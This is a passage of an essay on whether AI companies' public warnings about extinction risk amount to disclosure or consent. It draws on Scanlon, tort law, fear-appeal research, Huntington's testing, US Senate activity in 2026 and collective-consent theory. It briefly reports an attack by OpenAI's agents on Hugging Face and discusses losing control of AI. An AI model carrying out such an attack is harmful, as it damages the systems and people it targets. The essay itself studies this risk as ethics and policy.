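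On Stemplowska's own account, far fewer people lose their complaints. She assumes that the state of the world before people are born makes all their actions inevitable, and she doubts that foolish choices alone can then make them responsible for their injuries. She makes an exception for people who disregard others. If a woman climbs the fence because she expects a free health service to pay for her treatment, she is trying to make other people pay for her curiosity. Stemplowska thinks the woman has no complaint if they refuse.

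### When the fumes enter every house

Suppose the chemicals pass through walls and closed windows, so that people indoors breathe in as much of them as people in the street. The cloud covers the whole district, and nobody can leave in time. The officials give the same warnings as before.

The forfeiture view no longer helps them, because nobody had a chance of safety to pass up. Even Curious, who climbed the fence, is no worse off than if she had stayed home.

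If staying indoors helped a little, the warning would still count slightly. Suppose the chance of lung damage is 10% at home and 12% at the fence. By climbing over, Curious gives up at most her complaint about the extra 2 percentage points, because she never had a chance to avoid the other 10%. Likewise, if quitting would lower a chatbot user's own risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by 1 in 12 billion, then on the forfeiture view she gives up at most her complaint about that difference by carrying on.

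On the value-of-choice view, the warning also loses its protective value. In *Health Care and Responsibility*, Scanlon (2019) defines having a choice as having what happens depend on how one responds to the alternatives under certain conditions. Whether the residents breathe the chemicals no longer depends on their response, so the warning has not given them a choice about it. The fences are useless too, because the site is no more dangerous than the residents' own homes. But wetting the waste and covering the trucks still reduce the chemicals in the air, whether or not anyone has heard a warning.

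The officials may still be able to justify the removal. Scanlon thought they had done enough for Walker even though he never had a choice, because exposure was extremely unlikely and more protection would have cost too much. But when the fumes enter every house, nobody has a choice and exposure is certain. If the warnings had kept all but ten of the town's 10,000 residents out of the fumes, a thousand times as many people now breathe them. To keep the expected number of injuries the same, the officials would have to make exposure a thousand times less likely to injure each person.

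Voorhoeve's view has a similar result. Curious can no longer avoid the harm, so the officials should judge her situation only by how she ends up. Her situation under Inform Everyone is then as bad as Walker's under Vivid Warning, and the second ">" in the ranking becomes "=". Low Emissions is still better than both. Officials who want to protect people should therefore spend money on a better cover instead of leaflets.

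In a similar example, Stemplowska imagines being in Pompeii the day before the volcano erupts. Someone can offer her either a horse, which will throw her and kill her if she tries to ride it, or shelter in a bath house, where the eruption will kill her. Neither offer protects her, and she doubts that it would be better for her death to result from her own choice to ride. Residents who can choose only between breathing the fumes in the kitchen and breathing them in the garden are in much the same position. Her exception for people who disregard others does not apply to them, because they are not trying to make anyone else bear the consequences of a risk they chose.

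But Stemplowska also describes a case that helps the officials, in which a war-torn country must remove its waste immediately and can't afford a fence or a warning. Curious would presumably have no complaint about being hurt there without warning. A policy can therefore be justified without any warning if the need is great enough and doing more would burden other people too much. An AI company could make the same argument about its own work, but it would then be relying on the need and the burden on others, not on what it had told the public.

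### Whether choice has any other value here

Scanlon left representative and symbolic value out of the original case, but they may matter more when people can't protect themselves. A resident who knows the fumes are coming can decide to spend the day with her children or finish a painting. That decision reflects what she cares about, and she couldn't make it if officials kept the danger secret. Secrecy would also suggest that officials thought she couldn't cope with the truth.

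These are good reasons to warn her, but they don't justify exposing her. A man who tells his wife that he has gambled away their savings spares her from learning it from the bank, but she can still complain that he lost the money. Likewise, if officials announce the danger, she can't complain that they kept it secret, but she can still complain about the fumes.

Symbolic value can make an announcement worse. Scanlon observes that teenagers may feel humiliated when their mothers insist on choosing their clothes, because people their age normally choose for themselves. Adults normally expect a say in whether a stranger may put their lives at risk. A company that announces it will do this without asking them shows that it did not think it needed their agreement. Some people would find that more insulting than silence, though silence would leave them less informed.

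Scanlon's theory may also require more than a warning when the stakes are very high. In *Responsibility and the Value of Choice*, he accepts that in some cases people are protected well enough only if they keep a right until they explicitly and consciously decide to give it up. His possible examples are getting married and signing away a large part of one's property. He adds that other people's needs limit how much certainty anyone can demand. Still, if a person must knowingly agree before she loses much of her property, it would be strange if she could lose her objection to a deadly risk just because someone mentioned it in public.

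### Whether building advanced AI is like moving the waste

On Scanlon's view, the officials can defend digging up the waste only if the goal is important enough to justify creating the risk and they have done enough to protect people from it. In Voorhoeve's version, the case for removing the waste is overwhelming and no method would make the air outside safe. If people can't act on the warning, the officials' defence depends entirely on whether the project is necessary and whether the officials have taken every reasonable precaution.

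A defender of AI development could argue that humanity already lives beside a leaking dump. People are dying of diseases that AI might help cure, and AI might also reduce other dangers to human survival. If the careful companies stopped, less careful ones might build the same systems. The defender could add that the companies employ safety researchers, test their models and have asked governments for help. Like Scanlon's officials, they can't promise that nobody will get hurt.

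A critic would answer that the officials didn't make the waste, whereas AI companies are creating what they warn about and could decide not to build it. Some of the benefits may not require superintelligence, since existing AI can predict the shapes of proteins.

The argument about rivals is the defender's best, because a company that stops alone may make things worse. But it is a weaker defense of the industry as a whole. Suppose two contractors dig up a dump that would be harmless if left alone, each because he expects the other to dig more carelessly. Both may be right about each other, yet the town would be safe if they both stopped. A principle that excuses each contractor because of the other would leave the residents in a danger that neither had to create. The residents could reasonably reject it, at least unless the contractors had first made a serious effort to stop together. Scanlon's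 officials don't have this problem, because they decide for the whole town and the waste will reach the water if they do nothing.

The critic could also deny that the companies have taken every reasonable precaution. Hubinger says Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. If the officials sent out their trucks before anyone had designed a cover, they could not defend themselves by saying that the next town's trucks were dirtier, because they could have waited. The size of the danger matters too, because it is reasonable to spend far more on preventing a 10% chance of human extinction than on preventing a few lung injuries.

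The defender can fairly reply that researchers need to work with today's models to learn how to control later ones. Hubinger thinks the risk from present models is low, so this work may be more like testing a cover on an empty truck. That would help justify research on present models, but not building superintelligence before anyone has a plan for controlling it.

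## Whether a warning no one can act on is disclosure

Disclosure means telling people exposed to a danger what one knows about it, so a warning can be disclosure even when the people warned can't act on it. A doctor who tells a patient that his illness is incurable has disclosed something important, even though the patient can't use it to get well. So has a landlord who tells a tenant that her only staircase is rotten, although she still has to climb it. Most people would thank the doctor, but they would tell the landlord to have the staircase repaired.

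AI companies that warn of extinction are like the landlord, because they could do something about the danger. But people who hear their warnings may want to know for the same reasons as the patient.

### One footbridge or two

Under the *Occupiers' Liability Act 1957*, which applies in England and Wales, anyone who controls a building or land must take reasonable care to keep visitors reasonably safe. If a visitor is hurt by a danger the occupier had warned her about, the warning alone does not free the occupier from liability unless it was "enough to enable the visitor to be reasonably safe" (section 2(4)(a)).

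Six years earlier, in *London Graving Dock v Horton* (1951), the House of Lords had decided against a welder who fell from unsafe staging on a ship, because he had fully understood the danger. In *Roles v Nathan* (1963), Lord Denning explained what the Act had changed, using the example of a property that can be reached only by a rotten footbridge. Before the Act, the occupier could protect himself with a notice that the bridge was dangerous. Under the Act he cannot, because the visitor has no other way in. But if there is a sound bridge a hundred yards upstream and the notice directs her to it, the warning is enough.

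In the case, two chimney sweeps died of carbon monoxide poisoning while working on a boiler flue. An expert had repeatedly warned them about the fumes, and they would have lived if they had listened, so the Court of Appeal ruled for the occupier.

The Act deals with consent separately, in section 2(5), which says that an occupier has no obligation to a visitor for risks "willingly accepted as his by the visitor". A warning that makes the visitor safe can therefore protect the occupier, and so can the visitor's acceptance of the risk, but Parliament did not treat a warning as proof of acceptance.

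People who enter without permission get less protection. A revision chart from Oxford University Press contrasts the 1957 Act with one from 1984 that mainly concerns trespassers. Under the 1984 Act, taking reasonable steps to warn of the danger may be enough. That seems fair, since a trespasser can usually turn back.

AI companies do not occupy the land where the public faces this risk, so neither Act applies to them. But someone who hears that AI may kill everyone is like the visitor whose only way across is a dangerous bridge, because the warning gives her no safer route. Her position is worse than the visitor's, since the visitor can still decide not to cross and she is already exposed to the danger.

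### Warnings and safer designs

American product law has a similar rule. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a product can be defective in design even if it carries a good warning. If a manufacturer can reasonably remove a danger by changing the design, it generally has to do so rather than rely on a warning that leaves a significant danger in place.

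The Restatement illustrates this with a refuse truck. The back of the truck has a warning in large red letters to keep hands and feet away from the compactor. A worker jumps onto the rear step, loses his balance and gets his foot caught in the machinery. He had read the warning and didn't mean to put his foot there, but a warning can't stop people from slipping. He can therefore still argue that the truck should have had a guard, which might have saved his foot.

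Some products have dangers that no design can remove. A useful drug may damage the liver of one patient in a thousand. The manufacturer should still warn patients, because they can then decide not to take the drug. This is the closest product law comes to valuing information for its own sake, but even here the warning works by letting people avoid the danger.

A developer might reply that the Restatement usually requires an injured person to identify a reasonable alternative design, and that nobody yet knows how to design a safe superintelligence. This is a fair point about the legal test but a strange defence of building superintelligence, because it concedes that the danger has no known remedy. The Restatement also allows courts to condemn a few products with no safer design, such as an exploding novelty cigar, because they are very dangerous and almost useless. Advanced AI may be very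 useful, so the comparison with the cigar fails, but a developer who makes this argument is again relying on the product's benefits, not on the warning.

### Code orange

In March 2002, six months after the attacks of 11 September, the US government began publishing a colour-coded level for the risk of terrorism. The levels ran from green (low) through blue, yellow and orange to red (severe). The national level never fell below yellow.

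The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the system in 2004. Experts in risk communication told it that a good warning describes the nature, place and time of the threat and includes guidance on how to respond. Federal agencies and states complained that they had not received enough of this information when the threat level rose, and many had heard about the change from the news before the Department of Homeland Security told them. If police forces could not tell how to respond to an orange alert, members of the public were unlikely to know either.

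The department announced in January 2011 that it was dropping the colours. Representative Bennie Thompson said they had "taught Americans to be scared, not prepared". The replacement issues alerts about particular threats, each with an expiry date and, where possible, steps people can take.

The Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction drew the same criticism in 2023, when a professor of AI complained that it left people alarmed "without any possible actions we can take". The comparison is slightly unfair to the statement, which at least called on governments to make the risk a priority. But a rise to orange was also a signal for agencies to tighten security. Still, ordinary people learned from both warnings that they should worry more, without learning what to do about it.

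### What frightening messages do to people

Psychologists have long suspected that frightening people without telling them what to do is useless or even harmful. In a 1965 experiment, Howard Leventhal and colleagues gave Yale students a leaflet about tetanus. Some students also got a map showing the campus health centre and advice on fitting a visit into their week. About 28% of those students went for an injection, compared with about 3% of those who got only the leaflet. Most of the students must already have known roughly where the health centre was. Making the leaflet more frightening changed attitudes but had no clear effect on how many students got vaccinated.

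In 1992, the communication researcher Kim Witte developed Leventhal's ideas into a theory called the extended parallel process model. According to Witte, people who receive a frightening message first judge how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If the threat seems trivial, they ignore the message. If it seems serious, they judge whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. Witte calls this second judgement perceived efficacy.

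If someone who is warned thinks she can deal with the threat, she tries to control the danger, for example by getting an injection. If the threat seems greater than her ability to deal with it, she tries to control her fear instead. She may avoid the subject, decide that the danger is exaggerated, or get angry with the person who warned her. A more frightening message then makes matters worse, because it makes the threat seem greater without making her feel more able to deal with it.

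Extinction is about as severe as a threat can be, and one person can do almost nothing to prevent it, so Witte's model predicts that people who believe the AI warnings will tend to manage their fear. Two readers' questions from a newspaper's September 2026 question-and-answer session, reposted by Formosa Deportiva, fit different parts of the model. One reader could not see how AI would kill anyone in practice and found it all "too wooly to really take seriously". Another asked whether AI had passed the point where anything governments or companies did would make a difference. These are only anecdotes, but a more detailed warning might have helped the first reader, while the second needed a reason to think that somebody could still act.

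The evidence that frightening messages backfire is weaker than Witte's model suggests. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined 248 independent samples, totalling 27,372 people. It compared groups who saw a frightening message with groups who saw a milder one or none, and measured whether their attitudes, intentions or behaviour moved in the recommended direction. The average difference was 0.29 standard deviations (*d* = 0.29) in favour of the frightening message. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who saw that message scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was larger when the message told people they could deal with the danger, but it was still positive when the message did not, and the researchers found no conditions under which fear backfired.

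Not everyone accepts this. Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok had argued in 2013 that only experiments which vary both threat and efficacy can test the theory. In the few such experiments that also measured behaviour, they found that a greater threat changed what people did only when efficacy was high. They had far less data than Tannenbaum and colleagues, but it bore more directly on Witte's claim.

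Neither review establishes how people respond to a warning about extinction. Most of the experiments concerned dangers such as smoking or cancer, where the message recommends something a person can do and researchers can check whether she does it. The 2015 review gives good reason to doubt that frightening people makes them do the opposite of what they are told, but it provides less evidence about how they respond when a warning recommends no action.

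### A test for an incurable disease

Some people want information even when it can't protect them, as predictive testing for Huntington's disease shows. The disease gradually destroys a person's control over movement and thought, usually from middle age, and is eventually fatal. Each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the gene. Since 1993 laboratories have been able to test for the gene directly, so a healthy 25-year-old can find out whether she will probably fall ill at 45. For most of the time since then, doctors have had no way to prevent or slow the disease.

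Before there was a predictive test for Huntington's disease, well over half of the people at risk said in surveys that they would take one, but far fewer did. *22 Years of predictive testing for Huntington's disease* (Baig and colleagues, 2016) reports 9,407 tests in the United Kingdom between 1993 and 2014 and estimates that 17.4% of people at 50% risk had taken one. Estimates from other countries range from under 5% to about a quarter.

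People who take the test commonly say they can't bear the uncertainty or want to make decisions about children, careers and money. Some want to be able to tell the children they already have. *Reluctance to undergo predictive testing* (Quaid and Morris, 1993) reports that people's main reasons for declining included the lack of an effective cure, the greater risk to their children if the result was bad, the possible loss of health insurance and the fact that nobody can unlearn a result.

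Many of those who declined the test thought the information would change their lives for the worse. They would have had no reason to avoid it if it made no difference to them, so the fact that 83% have not taken the test does not show that people generally find a warning useless when they cannot act on it.

Bad news was also less damaging than many doctors had feared. Wiggins and colleagues (1992), in *The psychological consequences of predictive testing for Huntington's disease*, followed 135 Canadians for a year. By the end, participants who had learned that their risk had risen were less depressed than those whose risk was still uncertain because the test then available gave no clear answer or they had chosen not to take it. But the participants had volunteered and received counselling, so the result may not apply to someone who gets the news from a headline.

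Medical geneticists are more cautious with patients who did not ask. When a laboratory reads a patient's whole genome to explain, say, a heart condition, it may also find variants that predict other diseases. In 2013 the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics recommended that laboratories look for harmful variants in 56 genes and report them. It chose genes for conditions that doctors can prevent or treat, such as some inherited cancers. Patients can now opt out, and the list has grown to more than 80 genes, but it does not include the gene for Huntington's disease.

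These guidelines don't conflict with offering the Huntington's test, because a patient who asks for it can decide for herself whether the knowledge is worth having. Giving bad news to someone who has not asked should require a better reason than that it is true. It is doubtful that the AI warnings meet this standard, because company leaders broadcast them to people who had not asked and could not protect themselves. Some of those people would have preferred not to know, just as many people at risk of Huntington's prefer not to.

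But the geneticist did not put the gene there. If a laboratory discovered that its own chemicals had given a patient a fatal disease, she would be entitled to be told what it had done, even if she had not asked and nothing could cure her.

The AI warnings also contain much less information than a test result. A bad result turns a 50% chance of Huntington's into near certainty, and a good one removes the risk. Someone who reads that AI researchers fear extinction does not learn whether it will happen. She is more like someone who has just learned that her father has Huntington's, except that she cannot take a test to find out what will happen.

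### Four uses of information

People can use information about a danger to avoid harm, plan their lives, hold someone to account or act politically. The rules about footbridges and refuse trucks concern only the first use. They determine whether a warning fulfils the duty to keep people safe, not whether it discloses the danger. Someone can therefore disclose a danger fully without protecting the people who face it. Scanlon's account of why people value choice likewise allows that a resident who can't escape the fumes may have good reasons to want to know about them.

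The AI warnings are almost useless for avoiding harm. Even on generous assumptions, giving up a chatbot would lower a user's own risk by about 1 in 12 billion.

They are slightly more useful for planning. Suppose the nurse in Leeds believes Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade and wonders whether to keep paying into her pension. If the chance that everyone dies before she retires is 10%, each pound she saves is worth about 90 pence to her in expectation, ignoring everything else. She should probably carry on saving. She might take a long-postponed trip sooner, but a 90% chance of an ordinary future is a good reason to keep most of her plans. If the chance of extinction were 90%, she would have much less reason to save.

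A nurse deciding when to sell her house would need to know both the probability of extinction and the period it covers. In December 2026 Sanders quoted Hinton's estimate as a 10% to 20% chance of extinction within a few decades, according to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*. Because that estimate covers a longer period than Hubinger's, it implies a much lower risk per year. If she confused the two estimates, she could sell too early.

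People can hold someone to account for a harm they could not escape. Since 2014, English hospitals have had a legal duty to tell patients when a serious mistake in their care has harmed them. This usually comes too late to prevent the harm, but the patient can still ask for an explanation, complain or sue. With extinction, people have to demand explanations beforehand. The warnings help, because a chief executive who has put the odds of catastrophe at 10% can be asked under oath why he continues. They would help more if they described what the companies had done about the danger.

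### A warning to citizens

The fourth use gives the defenders of the warnings their best argument. Suppose an engineer tells the residents of a valley that their dam may burst. No resident can repair it alone and most can't afford to move, but together they can vote to pay for repairs. Her warning is therefore useful even though no individual can act on it. Hinton wanted to alert people so that they would press politicians to act, and the Center for AI Safety's statement was about what the world should treat as a priority. Both make sense as warnings to citizens.

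For residents to act on a warning about the dam, the engineer has to tell them what is wrong while there is still time to mend it, and they need a council that can order the repairs. If the person warning them owns the dam, they can fairly ask why he is still filling the reservoir. For people who cannot vote for Congress, the AI warnings are closer to news about a dam in another country. Americans have such a council in Congress, and the months after September 2026 tested whether it would respond.

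### What happened in the Senate

Sanders and Casar announced a "forthcoming" bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September, before Coxon resigned (Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Three days after the resignation, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quoted a House Democrat calling for urgent action. Senators from both parties were already working on a milder bill that might appear within a week, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026).

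One idea was to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). This would have given officials the information that the public warnings lacked. Separately, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on an AI bill of their own (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

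Sanders arranged a private briefing on 16 September for senators of both parties. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the speakers as Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the software platform Hugging Face that July. Hinton said people might have only a year left to put safeguards in place before they lost control of AI completely, according to *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu*, a Turkish report in Cumhuriyet based on NBC's coverage. Sanders said he saw a growing sense of urgency among members of Congress.

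Sanders and Casar introduced their bill on 23 September. It defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains or can destroy or disempower humanity. The bill would pause advanced AI, and a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would write the safety rules needed to end the pause. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* calls the "corporate death penalty".

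Several employees of AI companies endorsed Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said that on the current path the most likely outcome was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". People who agreed with him could act on his warning by asking their representatives to support the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave the bill little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress.

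The milder effort, the bipartisan Senate talks, had stalled by 29 September. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, Everett and Gold (2026) doubted that senators would even introduce a bill before the election. That month the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump that relied largely on voluntary measures, such as internal and external auditors.

In November Democrats won both chambers of Congress. In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Voters also approved 46 of 47 local measures to restrict data centers (Giella, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, 2026).

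The exit poll combined AI with data centers, which many people dislike for reasons unrelated to extinction, so these results can't simply be treated as the public's answer to the warnings. In another poll, 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on the environment. The ballot measures resemble Leventhal's map because they gave people something definite to do on a particular day, but there was no such measure on superintelligence.

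After the election, Senator John Hickenlooper proposed a special committee on AI and admitted that "there's a perception that we haven't done anything". Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed the proposal but hoped that the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

On 2 December Sanders declared AI a national emergency on the Senate floor. Only the president can do so formally, and no vote followed. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, reports that Sanders's bill had not moved since it went to the Commerce Committee in September. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January, when Democrats will control which bills get votes and which chief executives have to testify.

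Three months after the September warnings, the Senate had held a briefing and received a bill but had passed no law in response. The warnings were not the only reason for this activity. Sanders had been campaigning on AI for more than a year, and the Hugging Face attack had alarmed people before Coxon resigned.

Still, politicians used the warnings. Curi (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* that Sanders's speech drew on statements by Hinton, Amodei, Musk and others in the industry. He told senators that health officials would shut down a restaurant that made its customers sick, yet Congress was letting companies develop a product that experts said could wipe out humanity. His argument depended on the experts having said so publicly.

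AI companies may have moved further than Congress. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reports that the speech came after Amodei announced that Anthropic was halting development of its most advanced models because people might lose control of them. If so, Anthropic stopped without any law requiring it to. But two days after the speech, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) still described AI companies as pressing ahead with more advanced models.

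A warning addressed to citizens as a group also has to reach them as a group. In 2023 the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, held nine meetings on AI that were closed to the public and the press. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, argue that this secrecy helps explain why legislation stalled, because few people outside understood the proposals or the need to act. Schumer blamed Republicans, and both explanations may be partly right. Sanders's briefing was also private. Voters can't judge how their senators respond to a warning that the voters haven't heard, although senators may speak more frankly in private.

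A slow legislature does not refute the political reply. Three months is not long for Congress, and the valley's residents would still have reason to welcome the engineer's warning if their council was slow to act. Whether a vote by Congress could give permission on everyone's behalf is a separate question. But the reply justifies a warning only while citizens can still affect the decision. If Hinton is right that there may be only a year left, a company that warns people and then builds superintelligence before they can legislate is denying them the chance to act on its warning.

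### What a usable warning would contain

The AI warnings issued up to late 2026 were most useful for politics and somewhat useful for accountability. They gave people a rough reason to think about their plans but almost no way to protect themselves.

| Use | What the warnings gave people | What they would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | Nothing that protects an individual | Less danger, since more information would not help |
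| Planning a life | Personal guesses about different events and periods | The probability of a defined event by a stated date, with the range of views among staff |
| Holding someone to account | Public proof that leaders knew of the danger | What the company has tried, what failed, who decides to continue and what would make it stop |
| Acting politically | Alarm, and quotations for speeches | The next decision, its date, who can prevent it and which laws the company would support |

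A developer could announce, for example, that it plans to begin training a particular model in March, that its chief executive will make the final decision in February, and that its safety team does not know how to control the systems this may lead to. It could also say which test results would make it cancel the project and which bill it wants Congress to pass first. It could share details that might help rivals or attackers only with a regulator.

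Although that warning would not make anyone in Leeds safer that evening, it would give a Leeds member of parliament a date to raise with the American government and give American voters something specific to demand from their senators before February.

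## Whether a whole public can consent

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who reaches a canal just as the bridge begins to lift and asks the family in the back seat whether he should try to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström expects any sane passenger to refuse. He adds that the driver at least asked, whereas Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking.

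Nobody could get an answer from everyone on Earth, as the driver can from everyone in the car, and the answers would differ if somebody did. People who think AI companies need the public's consent therefore have to explain what would count as a whole public giving it.

### One refusal in a million

In medicine, consent gives the patient a veto. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains that one patient with no medical training can refuse a treatment even if many expert doctors favour it. Her refusal usually has little effect on other people, because they can still have the treatment.

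A veto over a shared risk is different, because one person's refusal decides the matter for everyone. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) imagined giving everybody such a veto. You could forbid him to drive in your town, since he might run you over, and he could forbid you to heat your house with coal, since the smoke might harm him. People would constantly block each other in what he called "a society of stalemates".

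If one person in a million refuses a proposal, a world of 8 billion people produces

8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000 refusals,

and a single refusal would be enough to stop it. Even a city of 700,000 would have about an even chance of containing somebody who refused, if each person decided independently.

Hansson later gave two more reasons why informed consent does not transfer from patients to whole groups. Planners often can't say exactly whom a project will affect, so they don't know whom to ask. More importantly, in his view, asking people for consent means asking them to accept a finished proposal. That may be enough for a patient, but people who would live below a new dam should help decide whether to build it at all.

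In *Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice* (2006), the philosopher Lotte Asveld argued that people dispute the aims of technology more often than those of medicine. Patients seldom dispute that curing disease is a good aim, so doctors can ask for consent without debating it. Opponents of 3G mobile phone masts, by contrast, objected that nobody needed them and called them "games-antennas for addicted consumers". Asveld concluded that consent to technology needs a more extensive procedure than consent to treatment, but should give each individual less power to decide the outcome.

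Extinction weakens some of Hansson's objections. A developer can easily identify whom it would affect, at least among people now alive. His examples of the veto also concern small risks that people impose on each other every day, and a veto over large chances of killing everyone would not block cars or coal fires. But such a veto would still let one person deprive the sick of a cure if advanced AI were the only way to find it.

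The objection to finished proposals is stronger here, because asking the public to accept or reject a 10% risk from superintelligence leaves out the alternatives, such as building narrower systems, waiting for better safety research or putting the work under international control.

### A say in proportion to the stakes

The philosopher Jukka Varelius replied that Hansson had given up on collective consent too quickly. He thinks a veto suits some collective decisions, and that in the others each person should have a say in proportion to their stake. In a decision about a new runway, a family that would lose its home would have more say than a passenger who would save ten minutes.

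Extinction risk puts everyone's life at stake, so on this view everyone should have a large and roughly equal say, wherever they live. That counts against letting one country or a few companies decide alone. It does not automatically favour a ban, because a patient who will die without a new medicine also has her life at stake.

A group can consent as a group only if it is unified and robust enough to act as an agent, according to an abstract in ISOS's *The 13th biennal collective intentionality conference* (2021). A company board can meet this condition, but humanity can't, since it has no shared procedure for making decisions.

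*From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes "collective consent assemblies" to govern the use of personal data, partly because organisations can't always ask each person for consent. An assembly on AI could hear from experts and draw up its own alternatives, which would answer Hansson's complaint about finished proposals. But somebody with authority over the rest of the public would still have to give the assembly the power to decide.

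### Consent to a changed climate

Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate to counter climate change, for example by spraying sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. Nobody on Earth could opt out of the effects. In *Consenting to Geoengineering* (2016), the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong asked which kind of consent such a project could obtain.

He saw little chance of getting everyone's explicit consent. The people affected would include future generations, who can't answer, and scientists could not tell anyone exactly what would happen. He also asked how consent could be voluntary when people who refused would still be affected.

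A planner could instead infer consent from how people behave towards similar risks. If they accept the danger of flying, perhaps they would accept an equal danger from geoengineering. Wong objected that this requires an objective way to compare the two risks, which deep uncertainty makes impossible. It also assumes that people apply the same values in different settings and keep them over time. And whoever compared the risks would be making other people's decisions for them. These objections apply at least as strongly to AI, since people have no familiar risk of human extinction to compare it with.

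The remaining option was hypothetical consent, meaning what people would agree to under specified conditions. Wong found this the easiest to apply because nobody has to collect answers, but he doubted that an agreement nobody had made could make a decision legitimate.

He did not conclude that geoengineering was illegitimate. He argued that researchers who insist on explicit consent usually assume a participatory kind of democracy, in which people must take part in the decisions that affect them. Someone who prefers representative democracy may think it is enough that people would accept the institutions that decide. So a critic who says that AI companies need everybody's agreement must also defend a view about democracy.

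Wong also distinguished whether consent makes a decision legitimate from whether it justifies the danger to a particular person. A parliament could have the right to approve the spraying and still owe an explanation to a farmer whose rains then failed.

### What Häggström asks for

Häggström draws on Hansson and Wong in his discussion of AI. He accepts that individual informed consent is the wrong standard for a large engineering project, because giving everybody a veto would stop technological progress, although without one some people would face risks they had not agreed to. But he thinks AI companies still need "democratically legitimate collective consent" to continue, partly because even successful AI would disrupt the labour market and transform the rest of society.

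He wants to get it through elections in which campaigns centre on AI risk and voters are well informed about it. In August 2025 he found that neither condition was met. The American elections of November 2026 came closer, since most voters in the exit poll said that AI and data centers had mattered to their choice. But those voters were not necessarily worried about extinction, and only Americans could vote.

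One could object that hardly any law would pass Häggström's test, and that if AI needed a special election, pensions would too. Voters choose between parties with policies on everything from tax to schools, and many know little about most of those policies. Yet people generally accept that a law binds those who voted against the government that passed it.

The objection succeeds against a literal reading of his demand. A legislature could authorise something by a vote after a long public debate, without an election devoted to it. But it is reasonable to expect a more explicit decision when the stakes are higher and the result is irreversible, unlike a bad pension law, which a later parliament can repeal. Many countries require more than a simple majority to change their constitutions for the same reason.

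### Research on patients who cannot answer

Someone who is bleeding to death can't consent to a clinical trial, but without trials doctors would never find out which emergency treatments work. In 1996 the US Food and Drug Administration therefore allowed some emergency research without consent. Its *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996) calls this a "narrow exception" to the usual requirement.

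The eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*, the government's online text of the rule, lists the conditions. Patients must be in a life-threatening situation for which existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory. Their condition must prevent them from consenting, and there must be no time to wait for a representative to consent for them. Researchers must also have no reasonable way of identifying them in advance. The trial must offer the patients a prospect of direct benefit, supported by animal and other earlier studies. An independent ethics board must approve the trial, and a doctor who isn't taking part in it must agree.

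Researchers must also consult representatives of the communities where the trial will take place and where its patients will come from. Before the trial begins, they must announce its plans, risks and expected benefits.

Neither disclosure nor consultation counts as consent. FDA's guide to the rule, *Exception from Informed Consent Requirements for Emergency Research* (2011), explains that a community cannot consent on behalf of its members. Disclosure is a "one way transfer of information", whereas consultation is a discussion that the ethics board considers before it decides. Researchers can't satisfy the duty to consult just by informing elected officials.

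By these definitions, the extinction warnings are disclosure. Altman informed elected officials when he spoke to a Senate subcommittee in 2023. The senators could question him, but they had no application to approve or reject.

### Fifty bracelets in Richmond

PolyHeme was a blood substitute made from human haemoglobin, the part of red blood cells that carries oxygen. Ambulances could carry it because it was compatible with every blood type. The FDA approved a trial of it under the emergency rule in March 2003, according to The Scientist's *Controversial blood trial continues*.

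*Human Polymerized Hemoglobin for the Treatment of Hemorrhagic Shock* (Moore, Moore and colleagues, 2009) reported results for 714 badly injured patients at 29 American trauma centres. Ambulance crews gave each patient either the blood substitute PolyHeme or a standard salt solution, chosen at random. At the hospital, doctors gave blood to the salt solution group, while patients in the PolyHeme group could receive up to six units of PolyHeme in the first 12 hours before they got any blood.

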